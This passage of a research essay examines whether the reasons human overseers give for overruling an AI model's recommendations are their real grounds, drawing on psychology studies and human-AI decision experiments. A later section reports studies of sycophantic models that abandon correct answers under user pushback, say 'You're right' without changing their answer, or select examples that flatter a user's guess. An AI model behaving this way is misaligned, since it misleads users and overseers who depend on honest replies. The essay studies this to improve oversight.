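The laboratory experiment in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* is less encouraging. Thirty-one students estimated the chances of two political events, including the re-election of Chancellor Kohl, after considering a supposedly random figure of 20% or 80%. Some listed three arguments that the event would happen, and others listed three that it wouldn't. Their estimates moved in the direction of those arguments, whichever figure they had seen. Listing arguments that the event wouldn't happen lowered the estimates of people who had seen 80%, but it also lowered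 the estimates of people who had seen 20%, which would already have been too low if the anchor had affected them.

Arguing against an answer may simply push people away from it, which helps when the answer has pulled them too far but does harm when it was right. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that the method can distort an accurate judgment if people correct for an influence that doesn't exist. If the fellowship requires an objection to every recommendation, its reviewers may catch more of the model's mistakes but also reject more applicants whom the model correctly recommended.

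### Scrutinizing only what one dislikes

People who are free to choose what to argue against mostly choose conclusions they dislike. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same descriptions of two supposed studies, one indicating that it deters murder and one indicating that it doesn't. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing and reported that their views had become more extreme.

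Researchers disagree about that last result. It relies on participants' own reports of how their views changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) also found that mixed evidence rarely makes moderate views extreme. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that people could grow further apart even if they evaluated the evidence without bias. The uneven scrutiny is better established because later researchers measured it directly.

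Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had 54 students rate short arguments, each with one premise and a conclusion, on both sides of seven issues, including the death penalty and parental consent for abortion. The instructions said to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premise. On five of the issues, students with firm opinions rated arguments against their own side about half as strong as arguments for it, and spent longer reading the opposing arguments. When they later had three minutes to write down their thoughts about a conclusion they opposed, they mostly listed refutations.

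Edwards and Smith attribute this to how people search their memory. An argument automatically brings some related beliefs to mind. If its conclusion conflicts with those beliefs, the reader searches her memory further for material that would undermine it. If it agrees with them, she usually stops there. She may believe she judged both kinds of argument the same way, because everything she found against the unwelcome one was relevant.

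People who know more about a subject can find more objections to arguments they disagree with. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments in which 262 students rated arguments about gun control and affirmative action taken from real political groups. Taber and Lodge told the students to set their feelings aside and rate the arguments fairly, because they would have to explain the controversy to other students. Participants still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. The bias was generally largest among those who knew most about politics or felt most strongly, and these people spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. The least knowledgeable participants and those with weak opinions showed little or no bias on most of the tests. When participants could choose what to read, the most knowledgeable picked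 arguments from groups on their own side 70% to 75% of the time.

This complicates AI oversight, because the obvious way to get better objections is to hire experts, and an expert reviewer who dislikes an applicant will also be better at finding something wrong with the model's case for him. Still, political knowledge isn't the same as professional expertise, and few overseers care about a chatbot's answer as much as these students cared about guns.

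Suppose ten of the fellowship's applicants submit joint software projects without stating who did the work. The reviewer notices the omission only in the four files whose cover letters annoyed her. All four of her objections are correct, so a colleague who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong. The fellowship could detect the bias only by looking at all ten files and asking why she didn't raise the same objection to the other six.

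### How well strict readers discriminate

Defenders of the argumentative theory can reply that strict readers may still be good judges of the arguments they examine. Someone who examines only unwelcome arguments will miss the flaws in welcome ones, but she may reject bad unwelcome arguments more often than good ones, as people did in the study by Trouche and colleagues.

It can also be reasonable to look harder at an argument because its conclusion seems wrong. If the reviewer has strong evidence that an applicant can't program, an argument that he is an excellent programmer probably contains a mistake. Taber and Lodge have some sympathy with this view, since a carefully considered opinion may be more trustworthy than a new claim from a political opponent. They also sympathize with the objection that people should judge new evidence independently of what they already believe. Otherwise, people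 can dismiss anything that might change their minds.

The quality of a political argument seems to affect how people rate it, but less than whether they agree with it. PsyPost describes research in which people rated good arguments highest overall. But when researchers rearranged almost the same sentences to reach a left-wing or a right-wing conclusion, people preferred the version that matched their politics, although neither version made much sense. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports an experiment in which agreement with people's beliefs affected their ratings about three times as much as the quality of the argument did.

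Even a reader who discriminates fairly well can do harm if most of what she reads is right. Suppose an overseer rejects 66% of a model's wrong recommendations and 41% of its correct ones, as participants did with their own arguments in the first switching experiment. If the model is right half of the time, 62% of her rejections will be justified. If the model is right 85% of the time, the share is

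(0.66 × 0.15) / [(0.66 × 0.15) + (0.41 × 0.85)] ≈ 0.22

Out of every 100 recommendations, she would reject about 10 wrong ones and 35 correct ones. These rates come from logic problems and may be quite different for real overseers, but with any fixed rates, a larger share of her rejections would be mistakes as the model became more accurate.

Strict scrutiny is more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding whom to reject. If her verdict is final, the fellowship would do much better to follow the model. If a rejection only sends the file to a second reviewer, the fellowship has to reread 45 files out of 100, but those 45 contain two thirds of the model's mistakes.

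### Whether the objections were the real grounds

Participants in these experiments were never asked to critique a model's reasoning before deciding, so the experiments support that practice only by analogy. The experiments also didn't measure whether people's objections were the real reasons for their judgments. After reading the supposed stranger's argument, Trouche's participants only had to keep or change their answer. Edwards and Smith collected participants' thoughts after the arguments had been rated, so some of those thoughts could have formed after the rating.

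In Taber and Lodge's second experiment, participants listed their thoughts about four of the arguments, half of them before the final questions about their opinions and half afterwards. If putting objections into words gave people new grounds, those who wrote first might have ended up with more extreme opinions, but the order made no significant difference. Writing the objections down therefore seems to have added little to what people had already thought while reading. The result doesn't show whether those thoughts had changed their opinions or only justified opinions they already held.

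Many participants also wrote only that they liked or disliked an argument or its conclusion, although the researchers had asked them to leave their feelings aside. A developer would learn little from such a comment and might ask for a proper reason instead. But "I don't like this" may explain the person's judgment more accurately than the objection they then give.

The fellowship could learn more by showing all its reviewers the model's recommendation and reasons, and requiring a randomly chosen half to write an objection before deciding. If that half overruled more of the model's wrong recommendations without overruling more of its correct ones, the requirement would have made them more accurate. To learn whether reviewers had based their decisions on their objections, the fellowship would still have to correct the flaws they cited and ask them to decide again.

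## How arguing for a verdict can create the belief behind it

Asking reviewers to write objections may also change what they believe. Suppose the reviewer has no firm view of an applicant, but the form requires an objection, so she writes that his joint project doesn't show independence. Having made the case, she may find it convincing. Her comment then matches her opinion, but only because she formed that opinion by writing the comment.

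### Debaters who come to believe their own side

It is usually hard to tell whether people argue for a view because they hold it or hold it because they argued for it. Debating tournaments separate the two because organizers assign sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports surveys of 473 debaters at four international tournaments. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, filled in a survey, debated for about an hour and filled in another survey.

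The surveys measured beliefs in three ways. Debaters estimated the probability that factual statements helpful to one side were true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated the chance that the proposing side would win most of the debates in other rooms. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a cash prize, so they had a reason to report what they really believed.

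| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the proposers | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that proposers will win elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online tournaments only) |
| Money for the proposers' cause, on a nine-step scale | 0.1 steps | 0.2 steps |

Before the debate began, debaters were already more inclined to believe facts that suited their side. The gaps in belief and confidence were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Earlier laboratory studies had found an average gap of 0.87, more than three times as large. The gap in donations before the debate was small enough to be due to chance. All these figures compare opposing sides, which moved about equally, so the average debater's factual beliefs shifted by only three or four points.

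Hearing the other side did little to undo this. At the online tournaments, debaters could think of more opposing arguments after the debate (3.5 on average, up from 2.8), but the two sides still disagreed about as much as before. When the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day, about 80% of the gap remained. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. Experience helped in part. The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among the more experienced debaters and 10 among the others, but both groups were equally biased about which side had the stronger case.

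On average, debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounted for 44% of the gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs. A debater who discovers real strengths in her case has gained new reasons to believe it, even if she looked only for arguments on her own side. The rest of both gaps is harder to explain. The estimate counts arguments without weighing them, so it may understate the effect of one very persuasive argument, or debaters may have wanted their side to be right.

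A reviewer writes a few sentences and isn't trying to win anything, so she may persuade herself less than a debater does. A shift of a few points wouldn't affect most decisions. If she thinks an applicant has an 80% chance of doing well, she will still accept him at 76%. In close cases, though, the direction of the shift matters. A fellowship that has all its reviewers argue against the model pushes them all in the same direction, whereas debaters' biases roughly cancel out in a tournament because half of them argue each side.

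### Assigned and sincere dissent

A reviewer who objects only because the form requires it is playing devil's advocate. The debaters' results suggest how that might affect her, and the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues studied how devil's advocacy affects listeners.

Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments. Each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two agreed with her that it should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, and others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate mostly thought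 of more support for their original view, while sincere dissent led people to think more widely.

In a follow-up, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) looked at the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. They also varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion and whether it matched the assigned one, and sincere dissent worked better in every case. According to Varol (2018), groups with an appointed devil's advocate did little better than groups with no dissenter at all. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that someone who sincerely disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending.

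Assigned criticism may still be better than some alternatives. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two opposing plans. The comparison didn't include sincere dissenters.

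A reviewer who privately agrees with the model might therefore write a token objection, find it easy to answer and become surer that the applicant deserves a place. The opposite happened to the debaters, who had to defend their assigned side in public and wanted to win. Nemeth's participants were listening to someone else, so these experiments don't show which effect would be stronger in a reviewer arguing with herself. A colleague who knows the form requires an objection may also dismiss one the reviewer sincerely meant.

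### Explaining a decision before and after making it

Psychologists call the expectation of having to justify one's views to others "accountability". Whether it makes people more careful depends on when they learn that they will have to justify their views and what they know about their audience. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

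People tend to become more self-critical if they learn, before forming a view, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose opinion they don't know. They can't just say what the audience wants to hear, so they try to anticipate its objections. In one of Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify their verdict in a legal case remembered the evidence better and didn't give too much weight to what they had read first. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), he adds that people must also respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He says most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

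Once people have committed to a decision, having to justify it can make them defend it. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) note in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that accountability sometimes makes people more attentive to evidence against their beliefs, but at other times makes them defensive and more willing to spend money on a failing project. In an experiment by Fox and Staw, decision makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

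A different problem arises when people know their audience's views, because they can choose reasons the audience will like. *Do the Right Thing* gives the example of an advertising agency, where research staff answer to supervisors who favour numbers and creative staff to supervisors who favour empathy and personal judgment. If both have to justify a decision, each may emphasize the kind of evidence its own supervisors respect, whether or not it is the most accurate.

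The form requires the reviewer to decide before she explains, which encourages her to defend her decision. If she disliked the cover letter and has already clicked "reject", she needs a reason to justify it. The fellowship could tell reviewers before they open a file that a colleague will question them about it, without revealing what the colleague thinks of the applicant or the model. It should also avoid hinting that it worries about reviewers agreeing with the model too often, because they would then know that disagreeing looks independent.

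Lerner and Tetlock also ask whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. Better memory for evidence suggests accountability can change thinking, since people can't remember evidence better just by wanting to look good. A more balanced written comment would be a much weaker sign of changed thinking, because the reviewer could add the balance after making up her mind.

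### When giving reasons makes a decision worse

People may choose badly when they have to explain themselves, even if they have nothing to defend. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that expert tasters had ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people think of reasons that are plausible and easy to put into words, such as a jam's texture, and then adjust their liking to fit them. In a 1993 experiment, students who gave reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks later.

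Both experiments were small, and a student who disagrees with an expert about jam isn't necessarily wrong. The poster experiment avoids the second problem by comparing people with their own later opinions. Neither result applies to all judgments. In the general-knowledge experiment by Koriat and colleagues, listing reasons for and against each answer didn't make people less accurate. Putting reasons into words may do more harm when people judge by taste or impression than when they try to recall facts.

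Having to justify a choice to others can distort it too. In a commentary published with Cushman's article, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier cite a 1989 study by Simonson in which people who had to justify their decisions were more influenced by logically irrelevant factors. These participants also thought their decisions would be easier to defend. In a study by Briley and colleagues (2000), giving reasons made people in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to. Altay and Mercier point out that each group moved towards what its culture approves of. This supports Mercier and Sperber's prediction that people who expect to defend a decision will favour one that is easy to justify.

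If the fellowship's reviewer starts looking for reasons before she has finished judging, she may give authorship more weight simply because she can explain it. Authorship would then be a real reason for her decision, and could make it worse.

### Avoiding a model's reasons

People can also control which reasons they have to deal with by choosing what to read. In Alex Chan's lending experiment, *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers with real money at stake and used an AI's predictions of who would default. The trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), states that participants decided whether a private lender would approve one or both of two $10,000 loans. Only some participants' pay depended on whether the loans were repaid.

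People who were paid according to repayment sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, which could reveal that it penalized women or non-White borrowers. They avoided explanations less when the researchers described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. So people seem to have avoided explanations mainly when these might tell them something uncomfortable. That fits wilful ignorance better than the innocent interpretation that they only needed the prediction to earn their bonus.

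A loan officer who avoids the explanation can honestly say that she relied on the predicted risk, but only because she hasn't read it. Similarly, if the fellowship rewards reviewers for choosing applicants who finish the programme, they may prefer not to know that the model marks down people from little-known universities. Showing the model's explanation with every recommendation would make it harder to avoid, though a reviewer could still skim it.

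ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when they were encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. The result doesn't show whether the reasons the officers gave were the ones that had persuaded them.

### Cushman's defence of invented reasons

Cushman, however, thinks that inventing reasons helps people learn from their own instincts and habits. When someone asks herself what beliefs and desires would have made her action sensible, she may arrive at a true belief even though it played no part in what she did.

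In one of his examples, a woman instinctively recoils from a snake without knowing that many snakes are venomous. Trying to make sense of her reaction, she concludes that snakes are dangerous. Many other beliefs would also explain it, including that snakes shoot crossbows, but what she already knows about animals rules that one out. In Cushman's account, she roughly follows Bayes' rule, which favours an explanation if it was plausible beforehand and would make the action likely. Her new belief can help her in ways the instinct couldn't, such as by letting her warn a friend or plan a route that avoids snakes.

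Similarly, if the stiff cover letter did reflect carelessness, the same carelessness could explain why the applicant didn't say who wrote the software. The reviewer would then have misreported why she rejected him but still identified a real problem.

Another commentator, Wim De Neys, offers evidence that people do find sound reasons for correct intuitions. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Some people immediately give the right answer, five cents, but can explain it correctly only after thinking for longer. They can check their explanation by adding up the prices, though, and the reviewer can't check a hunch about an applicant as easily.

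### Objections to Cushman

Several commentators doubt that the process is useful often enough. Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg argue that habits need frequent and clear feedback to become reliable. A driver gets it every day, while someone saving for retirement may not discover a mistake for decades. They imagine a worker who saves little because his older colleagues, who have more generous pensions, save little. He then invents a justification. If he knew that he was copying them, he could notice the difference in pensions, but his invented reason hides it.

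Jason D'Cruz distinguishes rationalization that extracts information from rationalization that begins with wishful thinking. His example of the second kind is a scientist who ignores sound criticism and tells herself that her peers can't understand her original ideas. Jake Quilty-Dunn thinks that people rationalize mainly to protect their self-image. He cites a study in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined than people who had eaten cashews to believe that cows have emotions. Eating jerky provides no information about the minds of cows, so the jerky eaters had nothing useful to extract.

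Altay and Mercier question whether rationalization is meant to improve decisions. They think people invent reasons mainly to look good to others and stick to them afterwards because dropping them would damage their reputations.

Stafford (2020) objects in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* that people rationalize much less than Cushman assumes. Stafford calculated how far people's ratings had moved in the experiments Cushman cites. Ratings changed by about 1% of the scale after researchers made people believe they had chosen one holiday destination over another, and by about 11% and 13% in two classic studies from the 1950s. Changes this small are poor evidence that people routinely reverse their beliefs to suit their actions.

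Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer argue that the reasons people give for their judgments are usually the real ones. They describe research in which 81% of participants said it would be wrong to push a person to his death to save five others. Nearly half of these participants said he had nothing to do with the danger. When the researchers changed the story so that he had tried to kill the five, only 27% still thought it wrong. This resembles fixing the flaw a reviewer cites and asking her again. But the change does more than remove one reason, since many people may think an attempted murderer deserves to be pushed.

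In his reply, Cushman accepts a distinction between "self-serving" rationalization, which makes people look good, and "self-benefitting" rationalization, which improves their reasoning. He grants that the effects in experiments are small, but thinks this is partly because researchers usually trick people into an arbitrary choice, which teaches them nothing worthwhile and so gives them little reason to change their minds. This is a fair answer to Stafford, but it doesn't show that people learn much from their real choices. Cushman himself says the key question is whether self-benefitting rationalization happens.

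The Weinbergs' objection seems the most serious one for the fellowship. The fellowship will learn how the applicants it accepts do, perhaps a year or two later, but it will rarely learn how the rejected ones would have done. If the reviewer is wrong to dislike stiff letters, little in her work will correct her.

### Reasons that don't exist until someone asks

Cushman and most of his critics assume that something caused the original judgment, even if the person doesn't know what it was. Many psychologists think that people often have no settled preference and construct one when somebody asks. In that case, a reviewer who is asked why she prefers one applicant may have no earlier reason to report, however honest she is.

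Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones argue in their commentary on Cushman that people with no strong attitude can form one by observing what they have done, without any discomfort. People who already hold a strong attitude feel uncomfortable when something conflicts with it, and they adjust their other beliefs to protect it. Asking a reviewer for reasons may therefore help her make up her mind if she is undecided, but lead her to defend her verdict if she has already reached one.

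If the undecided reviewer thinks of the authorship problem and then decides because of it, she has formed a reason for her decision. She is mistaken only if she says it had bothered her from the start. If she clicks "reject" more or less at random and finds the authorship problem afterwards, she is rationalizing, even though there is no better explanation for hers to conceal. Wu's annotators may often have done the same, since their choices agreed with the existing labels only slightly more often than a coin toss would have.

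However, people don't construct all their preferences from nothing. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, people's accounts of what they cared about in a home matched 100 of their choices quite closely. They may have settled on their priorities during the first few choices, but those priorities were then stable enough to describe. Likewise, the reviewer may have no view about joint projects when she starts reading them but a firm one by her fiftieth.

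### When an invented reason becomes a real ground

The reviewer may come to believe a reason she invented and still base every decision on the cover letter. The reason becomes a real basis for her judgment only when it affects a later decision.

In their commentary on Cushman, choice-blindness researchers Philip Pärnamets, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall report that when people accept a false answer as their own and explain it, their attitudes can shift markedly in later choices. But some participants later repeat their original choice, apparently ignoring the arguments they have just given against it. In the debate study, the debaters' factual beliefs kept most of their bias until the next day, though the researchers didn't follow them after the tournament.

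Altay and Mercier's account suggests that the reviewer is more likely to adopt a reason if she has given it publicly. If colleagues have read her comment about authorship, they may ask why she accepted another applicant with the same problem. A comment that nobody reads creates less pressure to be consistent. The fellowship could also turn the comment into a rule for all reviewers, but then they might follow it whether or not it convinces them.

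The fellowship could test whether she has adopted the reason by comparing how she treats joint projects before and after she first raises the objection. It could randomly choose half of the files with joint projects and add statements of who did the work.

| Joint projects accepted | With a statement | Without a statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before her first objection | 50% | 49% | 1 point |
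| In the month after it | 51% | 33% | 18 points |

In this hypothetical case, authorship hardly mattered to her before but clearly does now. Her original comment may have been a rationalization, but the same comment would accurately explain many of her later rejections. To rule out other causes, such as a colleague's advice, the fellowship would need to compare her with reviewers who read the same files but didn't have to write objections.

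The new reason may add to the old cause without replacing it. If she still rejects applicants with stiff letters as often as before, two things now lead her to turn people down, and she mentions only one. To detect this, the fellowship would have to vary the letters as well. It would also have to accept some applicants with unexplained joint projects to find out whether they really do worse as fellows.

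## What happens when the model answers the objection

The fellowship's reviewer could send her objection back to the model as well as filing it. The model would reply, and she could keep her reason, change it or offer another, which the model could also answer. Each round can show more about why she rejected the applicant, but only if the reply gives her a reason to reconsider.

### What a reply can reveal

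The most informative reply is evidence. Suppose the model points to the software project's change log, which shows that the applicant wrote 90% of the code. If authorship was the reviewer's only objection, she should now lean towards accepting him.

The model might instead agree that the file is unclear and argue that the fellowship wants people who work well in teams. That reply challenges the principle behind her objection. If she answers that joint work is never evidence of independence, the fellowship can check whether she has accepted other applicants because of joint projects.

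The model could also ask what record would change her mind. If she says a change log would, but dismisses the log once she sees it, she probably didn't base her verdict on authorship.

A change of verdict doesn't prove that the stated reason was real either, because she may give in to a reply that merely sounds confident. To check, the fellowship could sometimes send a well-written rebuttal of an objection she didn't make. If this changes her verdict about as often as the change log does, she is yielding to disagreement itself. She may also fail to notice that the model disagrees. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), crowdworkers sometimes read a model's pushback as affirming or neutral. The fellowship should therefore ask her to restate the reply before she decides.

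A reviewer who drops a refuted reason but keeps her verdict either has a further ground for it or is rationalizing. Suppose reviewers do this with 30 applicants, having privately listed all their doubts before the model replied. The replacement reason was on the list in 18 cases and new in 12. The fellowship then repairs the flaw named in the replacement reason as well, for instance by adding a fuller research plan. If reviewers now accept 11 of the 18 applicants but only one of the 12, most of the listed reasons were real further grounds and most of the new ones probably weren't. A new reason whose repair does change the verdict may be a case of formation, since the reviewer could have reread the file after the reply and found a better objection. As in any repair test, the fellowship would need some unrepaired files for comparison.

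### Discussing a disagreement

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that discusses disagreements with people. The study's 153 participants predicted whether a university would admit each of four applicants. One group worked alone. Another made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and could then revise their own. The deliberation group also had to say how much each attribute, such as grades, raised or lowered the applicant's chances. They then saw the AI's figures next to their own and could argue with the AI about any of them.

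The AI could change its view too. A language model scored the participant's argument from 0 to 1 on nine criteria, including clarity, evidence and logic. With S for that score and U for the AI's uncertainty, also from 0 to 1, its new figure for the attribute was

new figure = [(1 − U) × AI's figure + S × person's figure] / (1 − U + S)

Suppose an AI estimates that an applicant's grades add 13 percentage points to his chances, while the participant thinks they subtract 5. If U is 0.2, a strong argument with a score of 0.8 moves the AI's estimate to +4, and a weak one with a score of 0.2 moves it to +9.4. Any argument that scores above zero therefore moves the AI partway toward the participant's view. The score also doesn't depend on whether the argument is what moved the participant, so a fluent rationalization can shift the estimate as much as the participant's real reason.

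People who deliberated were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who saw the AI's prediction and explanation. People working alone scored between the two groups and did not differ significantly from either. When participants initially disagreed with the AI, those who deliberated switched to its answer 23% of the time, compared with 51% for the other group. Those who deliberated also accepted fewer of its wrong predictions (47% versus 65%) and rejected its correct ones about as often (32% versus 29%).

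These results come from cases that Ma and colleagues chose to be hard. The AI was right on only half of them, compared with 80% of the full test set. If people accepted and rejected its predictions at the same rates on the full set, those who deliberated would be right about 65% of the time and the others about 64%, so most of the advantage would disappear. The experiment also can't show that the discussion itself helped, because only the deliberation group had to break down their judgment by attribute before seeing the AI's.

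People sometimes gave reasons that the AI could do little to refute. In a pilot study, 34% of participants' statements rested on experience, personal beliefs or rules of thumb instead of the applicants' data. One participant valued the statement of purpose because it was the only place where applicants could show who they were. The AI could report how much statements of purpose had mattered in past decisions, but not whether they should matter.

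This may be why discussion sometimes changes nothing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split real lottery winnings with a charity. Some first stated a preference, then discussed it with ChatGPT or another person. Neither kind of conversation changed how people split the money. How much to give is largely a question of values, so the advisor may have had few mistakes to point out.

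### Questioning the person's own argument

Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, point out that most such systems ask people to reflect on the AI's reasoning, whereas theirs examines the person's. In their study, participants predicted whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price, chose which of its eight features supported their answer, and stated their confidence.

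A prediction model then calculates how likely the participant's answer is, given only the features she chose. It repeats the calculation with one feature added or removed:

change = P(her answer | her features and the new one) − P(her answer | her features)

For example, she might answer "high" because of the living area and the kitchen. If those two features give "high" a probability of 70%, and adding the house's age lowers it to 55%, she has overlooked evidence against her answer. The system points out any omitted feature that lowers the probability by more than four percentage points. It also questions a feature she chose if removing it would make her answer more likely, and looks for the set of features that best supports a different answer.

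The system first asks her how much her confidence would change if she took the house's age into account. It then shows her the model's estimate and the corresponding figure from past sales, and she can revise her answer or her reasons. It never shows her the model's prediction.

The study had 402 participants in four groups. One group had no help, one saw the model's recommendation with an explanation, one saw evidence for and against each price band without a recommendation, and one used the new system. The other three groups got help on ten of their 20 houses, and the model was right about eight of those ten.

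| | Recommendation | Questions about own argument |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the model's | 77.2% | 68.4% |
| Switched to the model's answer after first differing | 40.9% | 24.3% |
| Matched the model when it was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Differed from the model when it was right | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 5 | 3.33 | 3.89 |

Over ten houses, people who answered questions about their own argument matched about 0.25 fewer of the model's wrong predictions per person, but also 0.63 fewer of its correct ones. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly from any other group's, whereas seeing either the recommendation or the evidence for and against each band made people more accurate than working alone. The group that answered questions also reported more effort than every other group, and 75 of the 102 who gave a usable answer would have preferred a plain recommendation.

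Tian and colleagues describe the drop in shared mistakes as less over-reliance on AI. But these participants never saw the model's prediction, so they couldn't have followed it directly, which may explain some of the drop. The drop also appeared only among people who said they knew the housing market, were very familiar with AI or had a degree.

The system's questions come close to testing whether a feature really influenced the person's judgment, but the person's answers are still self-reports. If the fellowship used such a system, the reviewer might be told that authorship is a weak predictor of success. She could then give a better-supported reason while still rejecting the applicant because of his cover letter, which would improve her argument without making it the explanation for her verdict.

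### Models that give way

A reply reveals little if the model agrees with whatever the reviewer writes. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that chat models drop a correct answer on 10% to 80% of questions when a user challenges it, depending on the model and the wording. These rates depend on both the user's influence and the model's initial confidence in its answer, so a model that rarely gives way may only have started with higher confidence.

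In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, different instructions and had a simulated user argue repeatedly against its answers to factual questions. With no special instructions, the model ended with the right answer 59.6% of the time. Telling it to put accuracy before agreement raised this to 81.9%, and telling it to put agreement first lowered it to 8.7%. On a separate test without any pressure, the model scored between 53% and 55% under every set of instructions, so the instructions mainly changed how readily it gave in to pressure.

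Giving way is the right response to a correct objection. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore counts "regressive" changes, from a right answer to a wrong one, separately from "progressive" changes in the other direction. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both in small open models by replying to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With a as the model's initial accuracy, c as the share of wrong answers it corrects and k as the share of right answers it abandons, the challenge changes its accuracy by

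(1 − a)c − ak

One model, Qwen3-4B, was 66.0% accurate before it was challenged. When it could reply at length, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, a net gain of 5.7 points. When Lee cut its replies short, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and became slightly less accurate, though that loss could be due to chance. If c is the share of wrong answers a model corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons, a challenge improves accuracy only when the model's initial accuracy is below c / (c + k), which was 76% for the long replies. At the same rates, a challenge would make a model that was right 90% of the time less accurate.

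*Not One Belief* (2026) found no such benefit. In its experiments, challenging models without giving a reason made them abandon correct answers but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones. The length of the replies might explain the different results, since length had such a large effect in Lee's experiments.

An overseer usually gives a reason for an objection, and a plausible reason may make the objection harder for a model to resist. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), researchers gave models probability problems along with a wrong answer, presented as the user's opinion. Models did worst when the wrong answer came with a justification that another model had written while trying to solve the problem. The wrong answer was part of the question, not a rebuttal to the model's answer, but a well-argued rationalization from an overseer might sway a model in the same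 way.

A model can also say it concedes without changing its answer. OLMo-2 7B, another model Lee tested, began 80% of its long replies with a phrase such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. A reviewer who read only the openings would greatly overestimate how often she had changed the model's answer.

### How agreement makes a rationalization look confirmed

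Suppose the reviewer disliked the cover letter but wrote an objection about authorship, and the model replied that she was right. The reply seems to give her independent support, and the strength of that support depends on how often the model would agree with a bad objection. If half of all objections are sound, and the model concedes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones, a concession raises the probability that hers is sound from 50% to 82%. If it concedes 85% of the unsound ones, the probability rises only to 51%.

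Even if the model conceded only to sound objections, its agreement would confirm a fact about the file, not about her. Once the model agrees, nobody writes the change log, so she never has to choose between accepting the applicant and finding another reason. A developer reading the exchange would see an objection that still stood after a reply, and might give it more weight as training data than one that nobody had answered.

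*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that agreement of this kind can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from what she is shown. Suppose she thinks a hypothesis is 50% likely. An example that fits it is certain to turn up if the hypothesis is true, and has a one in four chance otherwise. Seeing one such example should raise her confidence to 80%, and seeing two should raise it to 94%. But if the chatbot chooses examples because they fit her hypothesis, they will turn up whether or not it is true, so her confidence should stay at 50%. If she doesn't know how the chatbot chooses them, she will become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

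They tested this with 557 people, who tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people who try such puzzles guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, GPT-5.1 showed them further sets of numbers that obeyed the rule. Four of the five groups compare as follows:

| Numbers the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
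|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sets chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sets chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
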